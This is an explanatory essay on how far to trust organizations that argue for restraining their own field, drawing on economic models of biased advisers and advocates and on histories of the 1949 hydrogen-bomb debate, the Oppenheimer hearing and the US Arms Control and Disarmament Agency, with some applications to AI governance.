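# Organizations that argue for halting their own industry, and what AI companies can learn from them

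## When to believe people who argue against their own field

Some organizations have the job of slowing or stopping their own field. The US government had an agency that argued for arms control while other departments built weapons, whaling nations voted to stop whaling, and tobacco and gambling firms have funded charities that work against the harm their products do. In 2026, AI companies and some of their employees asked for a way to slow AI, which made it urgent to decide how far to believe such organizations.

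An *insider* is a person or body that depends on the field for information, money, staff or standing. Insiders who run a reactor or a laboratory usually learn of its dangers before anyone else, but a halt would make them lose their income, their projects and perhaps their profession. Outsiders would lose little, but they often have to work from what insiders choose to publish. A listener may therefore have to choose between a well-informed source with a motive to play down the danger and a much less informed source without one.

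No fixed rule determines whether to consult a poorly informed ally or a better-informed adviser with a stronger bias. *The Choice of Political Advisors* (Migrow, Park and Squintani, 2025) models a leader who can consult either or both. As the informed adviser's bias grows, the leader may at first drop the ally, because doing so keeps the informed adviser truthful. If the bias grows further, the leader stops consulting the informed adviser.

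### Restraint bodies and their jobs

A *restraint body* is an organization within a field, or funded by it, whose stated job includes slowing, limiting or stopping the field's work. Its *mandate* is the task and powers that a law, charter or contract gives it. Four jobs appear in these mandates, and a body may have several of them.

An advisory body studies a danger and gives its opinion to whoever makes the decision. An advocate starts with a side and makes the best case for it. An inspector looks firsthand and reports whether what it finds meets a standard. A few bodies can also order work to stop, even if nobody agrees with their reasons.

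How much weight a listener should give an organization's statements depends on the organization's job. People expect an adviser to weigh both sides, so its advice is informative whether it favors halting or continuing. They expect an advocate of halting to call for a halt, so they discount the call. The value of an inspector's report depends mostly on how much the inspector was able to see. An organization that can order a halt relies least on persuasion when it acts, but it still needs enough political support to keep its powers after using them.

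### Access, culture and incentives

Three influences bear on what a restraint body says and on whether it deserves belief: access, culture and incentives.

*Access* means what information the body can see and who can cut it off. In his lecture *The Internal Organization of Government*, Tirole (1993) traced officials' power to their knowing more than the politicians they report to. Interest groups therefore have a reason to get officials to release only the information that suits them. Tirole's example is a polluting industrial project that will win approval only if an agency shows it to be profitable enough. Environmentalists gain if the agency withholds evidence of the profits, but they would gain nothing from this if the project reduced pollution. In general, a group has more influence over officials when it gains from a lack of information. A field threatened with a halt gains from a lack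 of evidence of danger, and it often holds that evidence itself, so it may not need to influence the official at all.

*Culture* covers shared training, friendships, careers and pride in the work. In *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis*, the legal scholar James Kwak (2014) argues that it can sway even a regulator who takes no bribe and wants no job in industry, because regulators lean toward the views of people they see as part of their own group, people of higher status, and people in their social networks. Part of his evidence comes from experiments. Swiss army officers in training trusted members of their own platoon more than members of other platoons, although the army had assigned them to platoons at random. In market experiments, players got better deals when researchers had openly given them high status, even though it was assigned by chance. None of the participants were regulators,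 so the experiments show only a tendency that regulators probably share. Kwak also describes a visit to a large bank in 2010 by staff setting up the new US consumer finance bureau. An employee of the bank's regulator told a bank executive "No, I'm one of you" when he mistook the employee for one of the visitors and introduced himself.

*Incentives* depend on who pays, appoints and dismisses people. The US Office of Thrift Supervision relied on fees from the institutions it supervised, and Kwak writes that it apparently courted them as customers by promising lax rules. Future employers also affect incentives. Between 2009 and mid-2010, 148 former employees of US financial regulators registered as lobbyists.

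### Capture

*Capture* is the process by which a body meant to restrain a field comes to serve that field's interests. Critics often allege capture, but Carpenter and Moss (2014) argue in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* that the evidence is usually too thin. They say a claim of capture requires three things: an account of the public interest that could be shown wrong, a shift in policy away from that interest and toward the industry's, and deliberate action by the industry that caused an appreciable part of the shift.

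The usual evidence for regulatory capture falls far short of proof, as an 1892 letter illustrates. Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became US attorney general, advised a railroad president not to seek repeal of the law that created the Interstate Commerce Commission, the federal railroad regulator. Olney wrote that the older the commission got, the more it would take "the business and railroad view of things." Scholars have quoted the letter for decades as proof of capture, but as Carpenter and Moss point out, it proves only that one interested observer expected capture to happen.

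They also distinguish strong capture from weak capture. Under strong capture, the public would be better off with no regulation or with an entirely new agency. Under weak capture, the industry's influence reduces the benefit of regulation, but the public is still better off than with none. So finding that a field pays for a restraint body, or dines with its staff, does not settle whether the body is worth keeping. Unions and activist groups can also capture a regulator.

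Cultural influence is the hardest kind to establish. Kwak concedes that it will usually be impossible to prove in a given case, because a regulator who has absorbed the industry's outlook can nearly always give respectable reasons for it. He also admits that some of what he describes falls outside the strict definition.

### Advice against a known bias

In 1985 the political scientist Randall Calvert argued that choosing the least biased adviser available can be a mistake. He found that when advice takes time or money to obtain and is sometimes wrong, a rational decision maker should, under certain reasonable conditions, seek out advisers who share her leanings. The result holds even if biased advice is no cheaper or quicker to obtain and has no value of its own.

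Advice is valuable only if it could change a decision. Suppose a minister is inclined to approve a project. The minister learns little if a known opponent objects, because that person would object to almost any project. But if a known enthusiast objects, something is probably wrong with the project. Myers (1998) applied this reasoning to foreign policy in *When biased advice is a good thing*, arguing that an unexpected recommendation from a biased adviser can warn a leader of harm in a way that a neutral adviser's cannot.

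The argument holds only if the listener knows which way the adviser leans, and roughly how far, and if the adviser's answer depends on the facts at least some of the time. Letterie and Swank (1997), in *Learning and signalling by advisor selection*, treated the adviser as a player in a game who chooses words for their effect, which Calvert had not done. In their model, a project is worth *p* + θ to the policy maker and *a* + θ to the adviser, where *p* and *a* are their known leanings and θ is an unknown that is equally likely to lie anywhere between −*t* and *t*. Only the adviser sees θ, and can say "go" or "don't."

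Suppose *t* = 10 and the policy maker's leaning is *p* = 2. Without advice, she goes ahead and gains 2 on average. An adviser with a leaning of *a* = −8 wants the project only if θ is above 8, and so advises against it nine times out of ten. From that advice, she can infer only that θ is below 8, which means θ is −1 on average. She still expects to gain 2 − 1 = 1 from the project, so she goes ahead anyway. She ignores every adviser whose leaning is below 2*p* − *t*, which is −6 in this example. The best adviser for her has exactly her own leaning and raises her average gain from 2 to 3.6.

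The choice changes if the policy maker also has to persuade someone. Letterie and Swank find that when a skeptical parliament must approve the project, she does better with an adviser whose leaning is closer to parliament's than that of the adviser she would otherwise choose. By the same logic, a government that wants a reluctant industry to accept a halt would do well to choose witnesses from that industry.

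A further, practical weakness is that a speaker may only appear to be arguing against self-interest. Large firms can profit from rules that smaller rivals cannot afford to follow. The economist W. Kip Viscusi suggested in 1992 that big US textile firms had stopped asking for changes to the cotton dust standard because the cost of meeting it kept newcomers out. Carpenter and Moss object that inertia or public support for the rule would explain the same silence. Either side could be right, and calls for a halt raise the same doubt. A leading firm may gain from a freeze that keeps its competitors behind, so its call for one is not necessarily against its own interest.

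### The same word from two bodies

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, shows how much the speaker's leaning matters. The rule multiplies the odds that the danger is real, as judged before hearing the message, by the probability of the message if the danger is real divided by its probability if the danger is not real.

Suppose a listener thinks there is a 20% chance that a danger is real. Two organizations investigate it, one that has a mandate to argue for halting and one that depends on company funding. The numbers in this example are invented.

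| | Says "halt" if the danger is real | Says "halt" if it is not | Chance of danger after "halt" | Chance of danger after "carry on" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Body built to argue for halting | 95% | 60% | 28% | 3% |
| Body funded by a company | 30% | 2% | 79% | 15% |

Out of 1,000 such situations, 200 are dangerous and 800 are safe. The body built to argue for halting says "halt" in 190 of the dangerous ones and 480 of the safe ones, so only 190 of its 670 alarms are right, or about 28%. It says "carry on" 330 times and is wrong 10 times. The company-funded body raises 76 alarms, and 60 are right. It says "carry on" 924 times and is wrong 140 times.

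When a body has a mandate to argue for halting, its calls to halt therefore hardly move the listener, but its advice to carry on comes close to an all-clear. Company funding has the reverse effect, making calls to halt more credible and advice to carry on less so. But the funded body also stays quiet about 70% of the real dangers, which the 79% figure doesn't show.

Which body is more useful depends on what the listener would do without advice. Someone who will halt only if the danger is more likely than not can ignore the advocate, because either of its answers leaves the probability of danger below 50%, at 28% or 3%. The company-funded body's "halt" would change that person's mind. A more cautious listener, who halts at anything above 10%, already favors halting, and only the advocate's "carry on" would change their mind. This illustrates Calvert's result that each listener learns more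 from the body that shares their leaning.

Often the two bodies will disagree as expected, with the advocate supporting a halt and the funded body opposing it. If their errors are independent, the chance of danger is then about 22%, barely above the initial estimate.

Access, culture and incentives all affect the invented percentages. A body that cannot see any of the field's work would say "halt" equally often in dangerous and safe situations, so its statement would leave a listener's estimate at 20%, even if its staff were honest. Pressure from a funder, or long friendship with the people under scrutiny, would make a body less likely to say "halt" in dangerous situations. A listener who does not know about this influence will then be too reassured when the body says "carry on."

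### Why opposed advocates can find out more

An advocate's call for a "halt" is weak evidence, but a single neutral investigator may not do better. Someone has to find the evidence before anyone can weigh it, and Dewatripont and Tirole (1999) argue in *Advocates* that a neutral investigator may have little motive to search on both sides.

Tirole's 1993 lecture contains a simple version of the argument. A decision maker can choose policy A, policy B or the status quo. For a technology already in use, A might be a halt and B a faster expansion. An investigator can look for evidence for A, for B or for both. Each search takes effort worth *K* and succeeds with probability *x*. If evidence turns up for only one policy, the decision maker adopts that policy. If it turns up for both or neither, the status quo stays. The investigator's pay can depend only on the decision, much as a lawyer's fee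 may depend on winning and not on the quality of the argument.

Suppose a search for evidence on one side of a question succeeds with probability *x* = 0.6, and a single investigator earns a fee whenever the decision maker leaves the status quo. An investigator who searches one side earns the fee 60% of the time. One who searches both sides earns it only when exactly one search succeeds, which happens 48% of the time (2 × 0.6 × 0.4). The second search doubles the work but lowers the expected pay, because conflicting findings leave the status quo in place, just as finding nothing does. Tirole shows that when *x* is above one half, no pay based on decisions will get one person to search both sides. Below one half it is possible but expensive. At *x* = 0.3, the investigator must be paid 3.5*K* on average for work that costs 2*K*, where *K* is the cost of one search.

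Using two advocates solves the problem. Each searches on behalf of one side and earns *K*/[*x*(1 − *x*)] if that side wins and nothing otherwise, where *K* is the cost of the search. If *x* is 0.6, an advocate wins 24% of the time and earns about 4.2*K* for a win, which averages out at *K*. This just covers the cost of the search, so both advocates search and neither is overpaid.

Several of the argument's assumptions are doubtful for restraint bodies. If the decision maker can pay for evidence directly, at *K*/*x* for each piece, one investigator does as well as two. Tirole admits that he overstates the case here, since people do remember who argued well and careers benefit from it.

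Concealment does more damage. The simple version assumes that every finding becomes public, but an energy ministry that discovers nuclear power will be expensive has no reason to announce it. When advocates can hide what hurts them, Tirole expects the status quo to survive too often, because one side hides evidence and the other has found none. If the status quo is a field already at work, the work continues. *Sequential Advocacy* (Beniers, Dur and Swank, 2003) summarizes an analysis by Paul Milgrom and John Roberts in which a decision maker who understands the advocates' motives counters this by drawing conclusions from their silence. She can do so only if she knows that there was something to disclose.

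Timing also causes problems. Beniers and colleagues split the search into two periods and found that an early success for one side discourages the other, whose best remaining hope is a draw. To keep the losing advocate working, the decision maker has to pay for draws, which means an advocate can sometimes get paid for doing nothing. Letting the advocates search one after the other reduces this waste, as when a spending ministry first makes the case for its budget and the finance ministry then looks for cuts. But this makes the decision slower or the search less thorough, and delay is harmful if the danger grows in the meantime.

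The model also assumes that searching for evidence is equally hard for both sides and equally likely to succeed. That will rarely be true for a restraint body that must ask the field for its data. Stronger disagreement doesn't always help either. Che and Kartik (2007), in *Opinions as Incentives*, find that an adviser who disagrees more with the decision maker works harder to gather information but reveals less of it, though the best adviser still disagrees to some extent. The theory therefore supports an advocate for halting who has real access to evidence and is paired with an opposing advocate, as long as the decision maker hears both. It gives much less support to an advocate working alone.

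### Costly signals

Advisers and advocates both rely on words, which anyone can produce. A *costly signal* is a statement or act that is believable because it requires a sacrifice that someone who did not mean it would be unwilling to make. *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek, 2021) describes this as separation, in which a resolved person sends a signal that an unresolved person probably would not, because of the sacrifice involved. In Bayes' rule, the sacrifice lowers the probability of seeing the signal from someone insincere.

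The standard classification of costly signals comes from international relations. In *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, Fearon (1997) distinguished *sinking costs*, which a leader incurs at the outset, for instance by mobilizing troops, from *tying hands*, where a leader makes a commitment and incurs a cost only if they break it and anger the public at home. Later work added two more kinds, which CSET, a technology policy center at Georgetown University, has applied to AI. The sender incurs *installment costs* over time, as with continuing checks on how data centers use their chips. *Reducible costs* come up front, but the sender can recover them later, as with investment in AI models whose workings people can interpret.

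A signal can require a large sacrifice and still fail to convince. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could convince rival states that it would not use very powerful AI to threaten their survival. One obstacle is that an aggressive state could accept a loss that looks large today, wait until it had the upper hand, and then break its word, because the prize may be far larger than the loss. Voters might not punish a broken promise that worked in their favor. Another obstacle is that aims change, because new people take office and because power changes the people who hold it. Patell and Guest do not think the task is hopeless, since a rival who is unsure whether the threat is possible at all may need only some reassurance to refrain from attacking.

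Giving up money or a project now is better evidence of an organization's intent than promising to stop its own work at some later date. The promise is easiest to make while the date is far off, and the managers who face the decision may not be the ones who made it. But even an immediate sacrifice is little evidence of the danger itself. A scientist who resigns over a risk has shown that their worry is sincere, but to judge whether the risk is real, a listener still has to know what the scientist was in a position to see.

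## The advisers who opposed the hydrogen bomb

Most of the people who advised the US government on nuclear weapons in 1949 had helped build them. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the civilian agency that ran the weapons program, took scientific advice from a nine-member General Advisory Committee, which Congress had created in 1946. Its chairman, the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, had directed the Los Alamos laboratory while it designed the first atomic bombs, and the other members had also led major wartime projects. The committee's job was to advise on the whole program. It was not specifically asked to argue for restraint, and it had no power to stop anything.

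On September 23, 1949, President Truman announced that the Soviet Union had exploded an atomic bomb. Some scientists and officials, among them the physicist Edward Teller, wanted to respond with a hydrogen bomb, which they called the "Super." An atomic bomb gets its energy from fission, the splitting of heavy atoms. A hydrogen bomb would use the heat of a fission explosion to start fusion, the joining of light atoms, in a form of hydrogen called deuterium. Deuterium is cheap, and the builders could make the explosion as large as they liked by adding more of it. The Atomic Energy Commission asked its General Advisory Committee whether to begin an all-out effort to build the bomb. Eight members met in Washington on October 29 and 30; the ninth, Glenn Seaborg, was in Europe.

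### The report and its two annexes

None of the eight advisers would endorse a high-priority program to develop the hydrogen bomb. In the part of its report that all eight supported, the General Advisory Committee (1949) called it "wrong at the present moment" to commit the country to an all-out effort, and hoped that "by one means or another" nobody would develop the weapon.

The advisers had serious technical doubts about the Super. Igniting the deuterium would almost certainly take tritium, another form of hydrogen, which reactors would have to manufacture. Only exploding a device would show whether a design worked, and many tests might be necessary. The advisers also could not tell whether the Super would destroy more area per dollar than fission bombs. They still gave a concerted effort a better than even chance of producing the weapon within five years. Critics later accused Oppenheimer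 of exaggerating the difficulties to serve his moral views. Herbert York, a physicist who had run a weapons laboratory, rejects the charge in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* (1975), arguing that an estimate made in 1949 could hardly have been more favorable.

Six members, including Oppenheimer and James Conant, the president of Harvard, signed a majority annex. They expected a Super to release 100 to 1,000 times the energy of an atomic bomb and to damage 20 to 100 times the area. (The damaged area rises roughly with the energy to the power of two-thirds.) They believed the United States could already respond to a Soviet Super attack with its existing atomic bombs, and that an American Super would not deter the Soviets from using theirs. They argued that the only reason to build something so large was to devastate a vast area, which meant deciding to kill a vast number of civilians. They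 concluded that a Super "should never be produced" and saw a chance to limit war by example by refusing to build it.

Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, both Nobel laureates in physics, wrote a separate annex in stronger moral language. They called the weapon "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light." They also wanted the president to invite other nations to join a pledge not to build it. They thought the United States could probably detect another country's test even without inspectors, and would still have its atomic bombs if someone cheated. The shared report describes their position as a renunciation conditional on the Soviet reply, although the annex only loosely links the renunciation to that reply.

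The advisers did not object out of pacifism. The same report recommended studying how to produce more bomb material, doing more work on atomic weapons for battlefield use, and continuing research on "boosting," which uses a little fusion to make a fission bomb more efficient. By Calvert's reasoning about advisers with known leanings, an objection from people who supported other weapons work deserved considerable weight. Oppenheimer's objection deserved somewhat less, because his colleagues knew he had worked for international control of atomic energy since the war.

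### The case for building it

The five commissioners of the Atomic Energy Commission gave Truman divided advice in their memorandum *Development of a “Super” Bomb* (1949). David Lilienthal, Sumner Pike and Henry Smyth recommended against developing the bomb for the time being. Smyth added that a decision not to build it would be easier to reverse than a decision to go ahead at full speed. Gordon Dean and Lewis Strauss wanted to approach the Soviets secretly about arms control and, if that failed, to build the bomb with the military's agreement. Dean feared that a public renunciation would hand the Soviet Union a potential monopoly.

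Senator Brien McMahon, who chaired the congressional committee on atomic energy, wrote to Truman that the opponents were contradicting themselves. They called the Super a wholly new kind of weapon but claimed that ordinary atomic bombs could do its job. By his figures, about 143 atomic bombs would devastate the same 1,000 square miles as one large Super. He saw no moral reason to accept killing with many bombs but reject killing with one, and he pointed to the wartime fire raids on Hamburg and Tokyo.

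The opponents' partial answer was that the Soviet Union had few cities large enough to need a Super, since Moscow and Leningrad covered only about 120 and 110 square miles, while the United States had large coastal cities that a ship could reach. McMahon admitted that American cities were the most exposed. That exposure made a world without Supers more attractive to the United States, but it also made a world in which only the Soviets had them more frightening. McMahon centered his case on the fear of a Soviet lead, warning that "if we let Russia get the super first, catastrophe becomes all but certain."

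McMahon also distrusted the committee majority's view that it was "by no means certain" the Soviets would have a Super within a decade. He noted that some of the same scientists had correctly predicted a quick Soviet atomic bomb when American intelligence expected it three years later. He was right on this point, since the Soviet Union tested a true hydrogen bomb in November 1955.

The Joint Chiefs of Staff (1949), the heads of the armed services, told the secretary of defense that it "would be intolerable" if the Soviet Union had the hydrogen bomb and the United States did not. They argued that military considerations decisively outweighed the moral objections, and that American restraint would not stop other countries from building the bomb.

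Strauss (1949), in *Letter to President Harry S Truman*, questioned the advisers' standing. He wrote that the AEC was competent to judge whether the bomb could work and what it would consume, but that its military value was a matter for the Defense Department and the effects of renouncing it a matter for the State Department. He also quoted a 1945 report in which a scientific panel, including some members of the 1949 committee, had recommended research on fusion weapons. Strauss doubted that the Kremlin would believe an American renunciation. Patell and Guest think a country that promised restraint with powerful AI would face much the same obstacle.

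### Truman's decision

Truman referred the question to Lilienthal, Secretary of State Dean Acheson and Secretary of Defense Louis Johnson, according to Air and Space Forces Magazine's *The Blueprint for Cold War Defense*. Only Lilienthal sided with the advisers. Truman complained of being "blitzed" into the bomb by the military, according to History Today's *The Development of the Hydrogen Bomb*, but seems to have had little doubt about what he would decide. A State Department official later recalled that when the three met Truman on January 31, 1950, he asked whether the Soviets could build the weapon. They said yes, and he replied that in that case the United States had no choice.

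Truman's public announcement was mild. In the Truman Library's *Statement by the President on the Hydrogen Bomb* (1950), he directs the AEC "to continue its work on all forms of atomic weapons," including the hydrogen bomb. British police then arrested Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had spied for the Soviets at Los Alamos. In early March, according to The New York Review of Books, Truman secretly ordered an all-out effort.

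The committee had the most authority on whether the bomb would work, and it thought the bomb probably would. Its reasons for opposing the bomb were mostly military and moral, and Truman could consult generals and diplomats on those, so the committee's expertise helped it less than one might expect. Secrecy also hurt the committee. Its members had asked the government to release enough information for a public statement of policy, but the argument stayed almost entirely inside the government until the press took it up in January, too late to build support for restraint.

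Truman could also treat the first step as a modest program to find out whether the weapon was feasible. His three advisers recognized the danger in this. *NSC 68*, a National Security Council review of strategy that Truman ordered on the same day, quotes them asking whether such a program "prejudges the more fundamental decisions" that would follow a successful test. The 1949 report had already given grounds for worry, because the only way to establish that a Super worked was to build and explode one.

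No member resigned over the decision. Oppenheimer later testified that Acheson had sent word asking them not to resign or make public statements. Resigning would have been credible evidence of how seriously they took the danger, but it would also have ended their access to the program.

York argues that following their advice would not have been a disaster. He imagines a United States that gives up the Super but improves its fission bombs, while the Soviets carry on as they did. In August 1953 the Soviets test a bomb that draws part of its energy from fusion, and the United States, which already has a 500-kiloton fission bomb (equal to 500,000 tons of TNT), starts a crash program. Even if the Soviets then test a true hydrogen bomb in November 1955, York expects the Americans to reach the same point between September 1955 and April 1956. A gap of a few months would have mattered little, because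 building a stockpile takes years. He thinks the Soviets would more likely have taken longer, since they would have had no American test to spur them on and no fallout from it to study.

York's reconstruction supports the committee's argument about safety more than its hope of setting an example. He gives much less than an even chance to the best outcome, in which nobody builds the weapon before leaders more interested in arms control take office. Andrei Sakharov, a leading designer of the Soviet bomb, was more pessimistic. He wrote in his memoirs that Stalin's government would have gone ahead anyway and seen American restraint as a trick or a sign of weakness.

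### The "technically sweet" design

For more than a year after Truman's order, the scientists did not know how to build the bomb. Los Alamos' *Status of the Thermonuclear Program* (1950), written in response to questions from the advisory committee, left open whether any such weapon was feasible. The laboratory's main design required deuterium lit at one end of a cylinder to burn along its length, and the staff did not know whether it would.

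In early 1951 Teller and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam found another way, which was to use the energy from a fission explosion to compress a separate mass of fusion fuel before igniting it. Compressed fuel reacts much faster, so it can burn before it loses too much heat, and a small fission bomb can set off a fusion explosion of almost any size. That June Oppenheimer chaired a meeting at Princeton where committee members, AEC commissioners and weapons scientists heard about the design, and the advisers supported going ahead. The first full test, on November 1, 1952, released as much energy as 10 million tons of TNT.

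In his 1954 testimony, Oppenheimer explained the change. He said the 1949 program had been "a tortured thing" that made little technical sense, so one could argue that the country should not want the bomb even if it could have it. The 1951 design was "technically so sweet that you could not argue about that." He offered a general rule, which he also applied to the atomic bomb: "when you see something that is technically sweet, you go ahead and do it," and you argue about what to do with it only after it works.

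This is hard to reconcile with the 1949 report's moral objection to a weapon of unlimited power, because a design that worked made that danger greater. If that objection had been the main reason for opposing the bomb, the new design should have hardened the opposition. Doubts about feasibility seem to have made restraint easier to accept, even for people who sincerely gave other reasons.

Technical appeal was only part of the explanation. The president had already made his decision when the Korean War began in June 1950. Fermi, who had called the weapon evil, spent part of that summer at Los Alamos calculating whether the old design would burn, months before anyone had a technically attractive one. An attractive design also gave new reason to fear that the Soviets would find it. And Oppenheimer was testifying against a charge that he had obstructed the program, so he had a motive to stress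 how readily he had dropped his opposition. Yet in 1952 a State Department panel that he chaired had suggested postponing the first test.

Success led to more effort on the hydrogen bomb. William Foster, then acting secretary of defense, wrote in *Intensification of the Thermonuclear Weapons Program* that recent developments were so significant that the government should re-evaluate its work on the weapon. He later became the first head of the US agency with a legal mandate to argue for arms control.

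### The 1954 hearing

In November 1953 William Borden, McMahon's former chief of staff, wrote to the FBI that Oppenheimer was probably a Soviet agent. President Eisenhower ordered officials to cut Oppenheimer off from secret information, and the AEC, now chaired by Strauss, suspended his security clearance in December. Most of the charges concerned his ties to Communists before and during the war. The last charge was that he had opposed the hydrogen bomb, continued to oppose it after Truman's order, and discouraged other scientists from working on it.

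A three-member board heard the case in April and May 1954. The AEC's lawyer, Roger Robb, used the 1949 annex against Oppenheimer, who had chaired the committee. In the exchange printed in Time's *The Oppenheimer Case*, Oppenheimer says the committee had told the AEC that its opposition was not unqualified and permanent. Robb then quotes the words "should never be produced," and Oppenheimer concedes that the annex opposed the program itself, not just a crash effort. Members had written the annex as confidential advice, but Oppenheimer now had to defend its wording as evidence about his reliability.

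In *Testimony in the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer*, Teller said he did not want to suggest that Oppenheimer was disloyal. But he added, as he recalled in an interview for Web of Stories, that he would like to see the country's security "in hands which I understand better and therefore can trust." Others defended Oppenheimer, including some who had disagreed with him about the bomb. Dean, who in 1949 had argued against renouncing the bomb, called him "a man of complete integrity" (transcript in *In the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer*, ed. Polenberg, 2002).

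All three board members found Oppenheimer loyal, but they voted two to one against restoring his clearance. The majority's reasons included his conduct over the hydrogen bomb. On June 29, the day before his consulting contract was due to expire, the AEC upheld the result four to one, with Smyth dissenting. The AEC majority cited his associations and what it called defects of character, and said it had not relied on his views about the bomb.

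Much of this was particular to Oppenheimer. During the war his friend Haakon Chevalier had told him of a way to pass secrets to the Soviets, and Oppenheimer later gave security officers a false account of the conversation. Strauss disliked him personally, and fear of Communists in government was near its height. Opposing the Super was not enough to end a career. Rabi, who had signed the harsher annex, succeeded Oppenheimer as the committee's chairman in 1952 and still held that post during the hearing.

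Any adviser to a secret program depends on a clearance, as Oppenheimer did. The agency that receives the advice also decides whether the adviser can see the information needed to give it, and it can shut the adviser out without making an accusation. As Rabi testified at Oppenheimer's hearing, "if you don't want to consult the guy, you don't consult him." The hearing added the threat that an agency might treat unwelcome advice as a sign of untrustworthiness.

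It is hard to know how many advisers this silenced, because people who keep quiet leave little record. Nearly 500 scientists at Los Alamos signed a protest, and many physicists shunned Teller for years. Some insiders kept arguing for restraint. Rabi and Hans Bethe, another physicist who had testified for Oppenheimer, advised Eisenhower's government before its 1958 moratorium on nuclear tests.

On December 16, 2022, the Department of Energy, which had inherited the AEC's responsibilities, vacated the 1954 decision. In *Secretary Granholm Statement on DOE Order Vacating 1954 Atomic Energy Commission Decision* (2022), Jennifer Granholm, then secretary of energy, cites a flawed process that broke the AEC's own regulations, as well as evidence of bias that had emerged since 1954. The FBI, for instance, had listened in on Oppenheimer's conversations with his lawyers and passed reports to Strauss.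 Oppenheimer had died in 1967 without regaining his clearance.

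## The US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency

Congress created the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (ACDA) in September 1961 to argue for arms control inside the government. The agency advised the president, studied possible agreements and negotiated with other countries, but it had no power to stop a weapons program. Its first director was William Foster, a former deputy secretary of defense, and it usually had a staff of about 200. The State Department absorbed the agency in April 1999.

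### Why Congress wanted a separate agency

President Eisenhower had already tried two other arrangements. In 1955 he brought Harold Stassen, a former governor of Minnesota, into the White House to lead disarmament policy, but Stassen clashed with the secretary of state, John Foster Dulles. In 1960 the State Department gathered its disarmament staff into a single office. James Goodby, who later worked on nuclear testing at ACDA, describes the 1960 change in *The US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency in 1961–63* as a political response to John F. Kennedy's charge that Eisenhower had not taken arms control seriously enough.

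Kennedy wanted something stronger once he became president. According to Thomas Graham, for many years the agency's general counsel and later its acting director, Kennedy's adviser John McCloy told the Senate, in effect, that arms control was too important to be "buried in the State Department" (*A Return to Arms Control and Non-Proliferation Process*, 2008). Dean Rusk, Kennedy's secretary of state, also backed the bill, and his testimony was persuasive because his own department would lose the work. He testified that disarmament raised technical, scientific and military problems that went "beyond the operational functions the Department is designed to handle."

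The main argument for an agency separate from the State Department was that the department exists to maintain good relations with other countries, while arms control often means pressing or accusing them. A complaint to Pakistan about its nuclear program, for example, makes work harder for the diplomats who deal with Pakistan. Graham writes that when such disputes stay inside the department, short-term relations usually take priority. John Holum, the agency's last director, adds in *Revisiting Arms Control Organization, Again* that Congress also wanted a counterweight to the armed forces, which tend to oppose any limit on their own options.

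Former defense secretary Robert Lovett testified against the bill, warning that the agency might become "a sort of bureau of beatniks." Krepon's *ACDA* describes how the agency's founders tried to reassure such skeptics. They put Lovett on its advisory committee, and Kennedy chose a Republican, Foster, as director.

The 1961 law made the director the principal adviser on arms control to both the president and the secretary of state. The director could take a disagreement with the secretary to the president and had a place in National Security Council debates. The agency had its own budget, lawyers and scientists, and from the early 1980s a separate bureau that judged whether other countries were keeping their agreements. The law also allowed the agency to run inspections abroad, but it never did. *An ambitious arms control agenda requires a new organization* (Goodby and Koplow, 2021) argues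 that the cost and size of such work would have distracted the agency from policy.

These powers had limits. The director worked under the secretary of state, the staff had offices in the State Department building, and the law required arms control policy to fit national security policy as a whole. The agency depended on the departments that built and used American weapons for information about them. Krepon, who worked there in the late 1970s, recalls that it "never felt independent." The president also chose the director, so a president who disliked arms control could appoint someone who agreed.

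### The test ban and the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The agency's first success was the Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963. Negotiators had been trying since 1958 to ban all nuclear tests, but the instruments of the time could not reliably distinguish underground explosions from earthquakes, and the Soviet Union would not accept the inspections the West wanted. In the summer of 1962, ACDA's staff drafted a narrower treaty that banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. That August, the United States and Britain offered both a total ban and the narrower treaty, which they presented as a first step.

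Goodby thinks that without ACDA the key decisions would probably have waited for the second term Kennedy expected. Rusk preferred working on a declaration against spreading nuclear weapons, and the chiefs of the armed services said in July 1963 that the limited treaty was against the national interest. The diplomats who favored a test ban had moved from the State Department to ACDA, where they gained scientific colleagues and a director who would fight for them. But Goodby also credits Kennedy's interest, pressure from the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, and the fright of the Cuban missile crisis. He was describing his own former office, and the other causes could have been enough without ACDA.

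Former officials give ACDA even more credit for the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, under which countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them. Parts of the State Department wanted a Multilateral Force, a nuclear-armed fleet run jointly by NATO members, but the Soviet Union would not accept a treaty that left room for West Germany to share in such a force. Graham writes that ACDA argued for the treaty "almost single-handedly" within the executive branch, and that without an independent agency the treaty might never have existed. In *Looking Back*, Holum likewise says that the agency championed the treaty while the State Department sided with friendly countries that hoped to keep a nuclear option.

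There is good evidence that ACDA led the effort. Even the Stimson Center's *The U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency* (1992), which harshly criticizes the agency's later condition, counts the treaty among the agency's successes. It is harder to show that the treaty depended on the agency's independence. Goodby traces the treaty back to Rusk's own interest in nonproliferation, and Macmillan had wanted such an agreement since before 1963. State Department supporters of the Multilateral Force had much the same aim as the treaty's supporters, which was to keep West Germany from building its own arsenal.

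Someone in Washington would therefore probably have proposed a nonproliferation agreement anyway. But an office inside the State Department would have had more trouble pressing for it against the department's European bureau, which supported the NATO force. ACDA could keep the treaty under consideration until the president was ready to choose it, which probably affected the treaty's timing and content. The agency had this freedom partly because of Secretary Rusk, whose support Graham credits for some of its early success.

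### SALT I and the 1973 budget cut

Gerard Smith, the second director, led the American delegation at the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I) with the Soviet Union. The talks ended in 1972 with a temporary limit on long-range missiles and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which restricted defenses against them. Smith often did not know what his own government was offering, because Henry Kissinger, President Nixon's national security adviser, was negotiating privately with the Soviets. According to Krepon, Kissinger also kept government experts busy with analysis that led nowhere. The agency annoyed Nixon and Kissinger by warning against missiles with several warheads and against nationwide missile defenses.

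ACDA's officials defended the agreements loyally, and the agency suffered for it. Senator Henry Jackson attacked the SALT I terms, and in 1973 the White House cut the agency's budget by 30%. Nixon's press secretary described what remained as "a research and staffing agency." Smith's role as principal adviser on arms control had made his agency an easy target for people who disliked the agreements, even though he had not been able to see the real negotiation.

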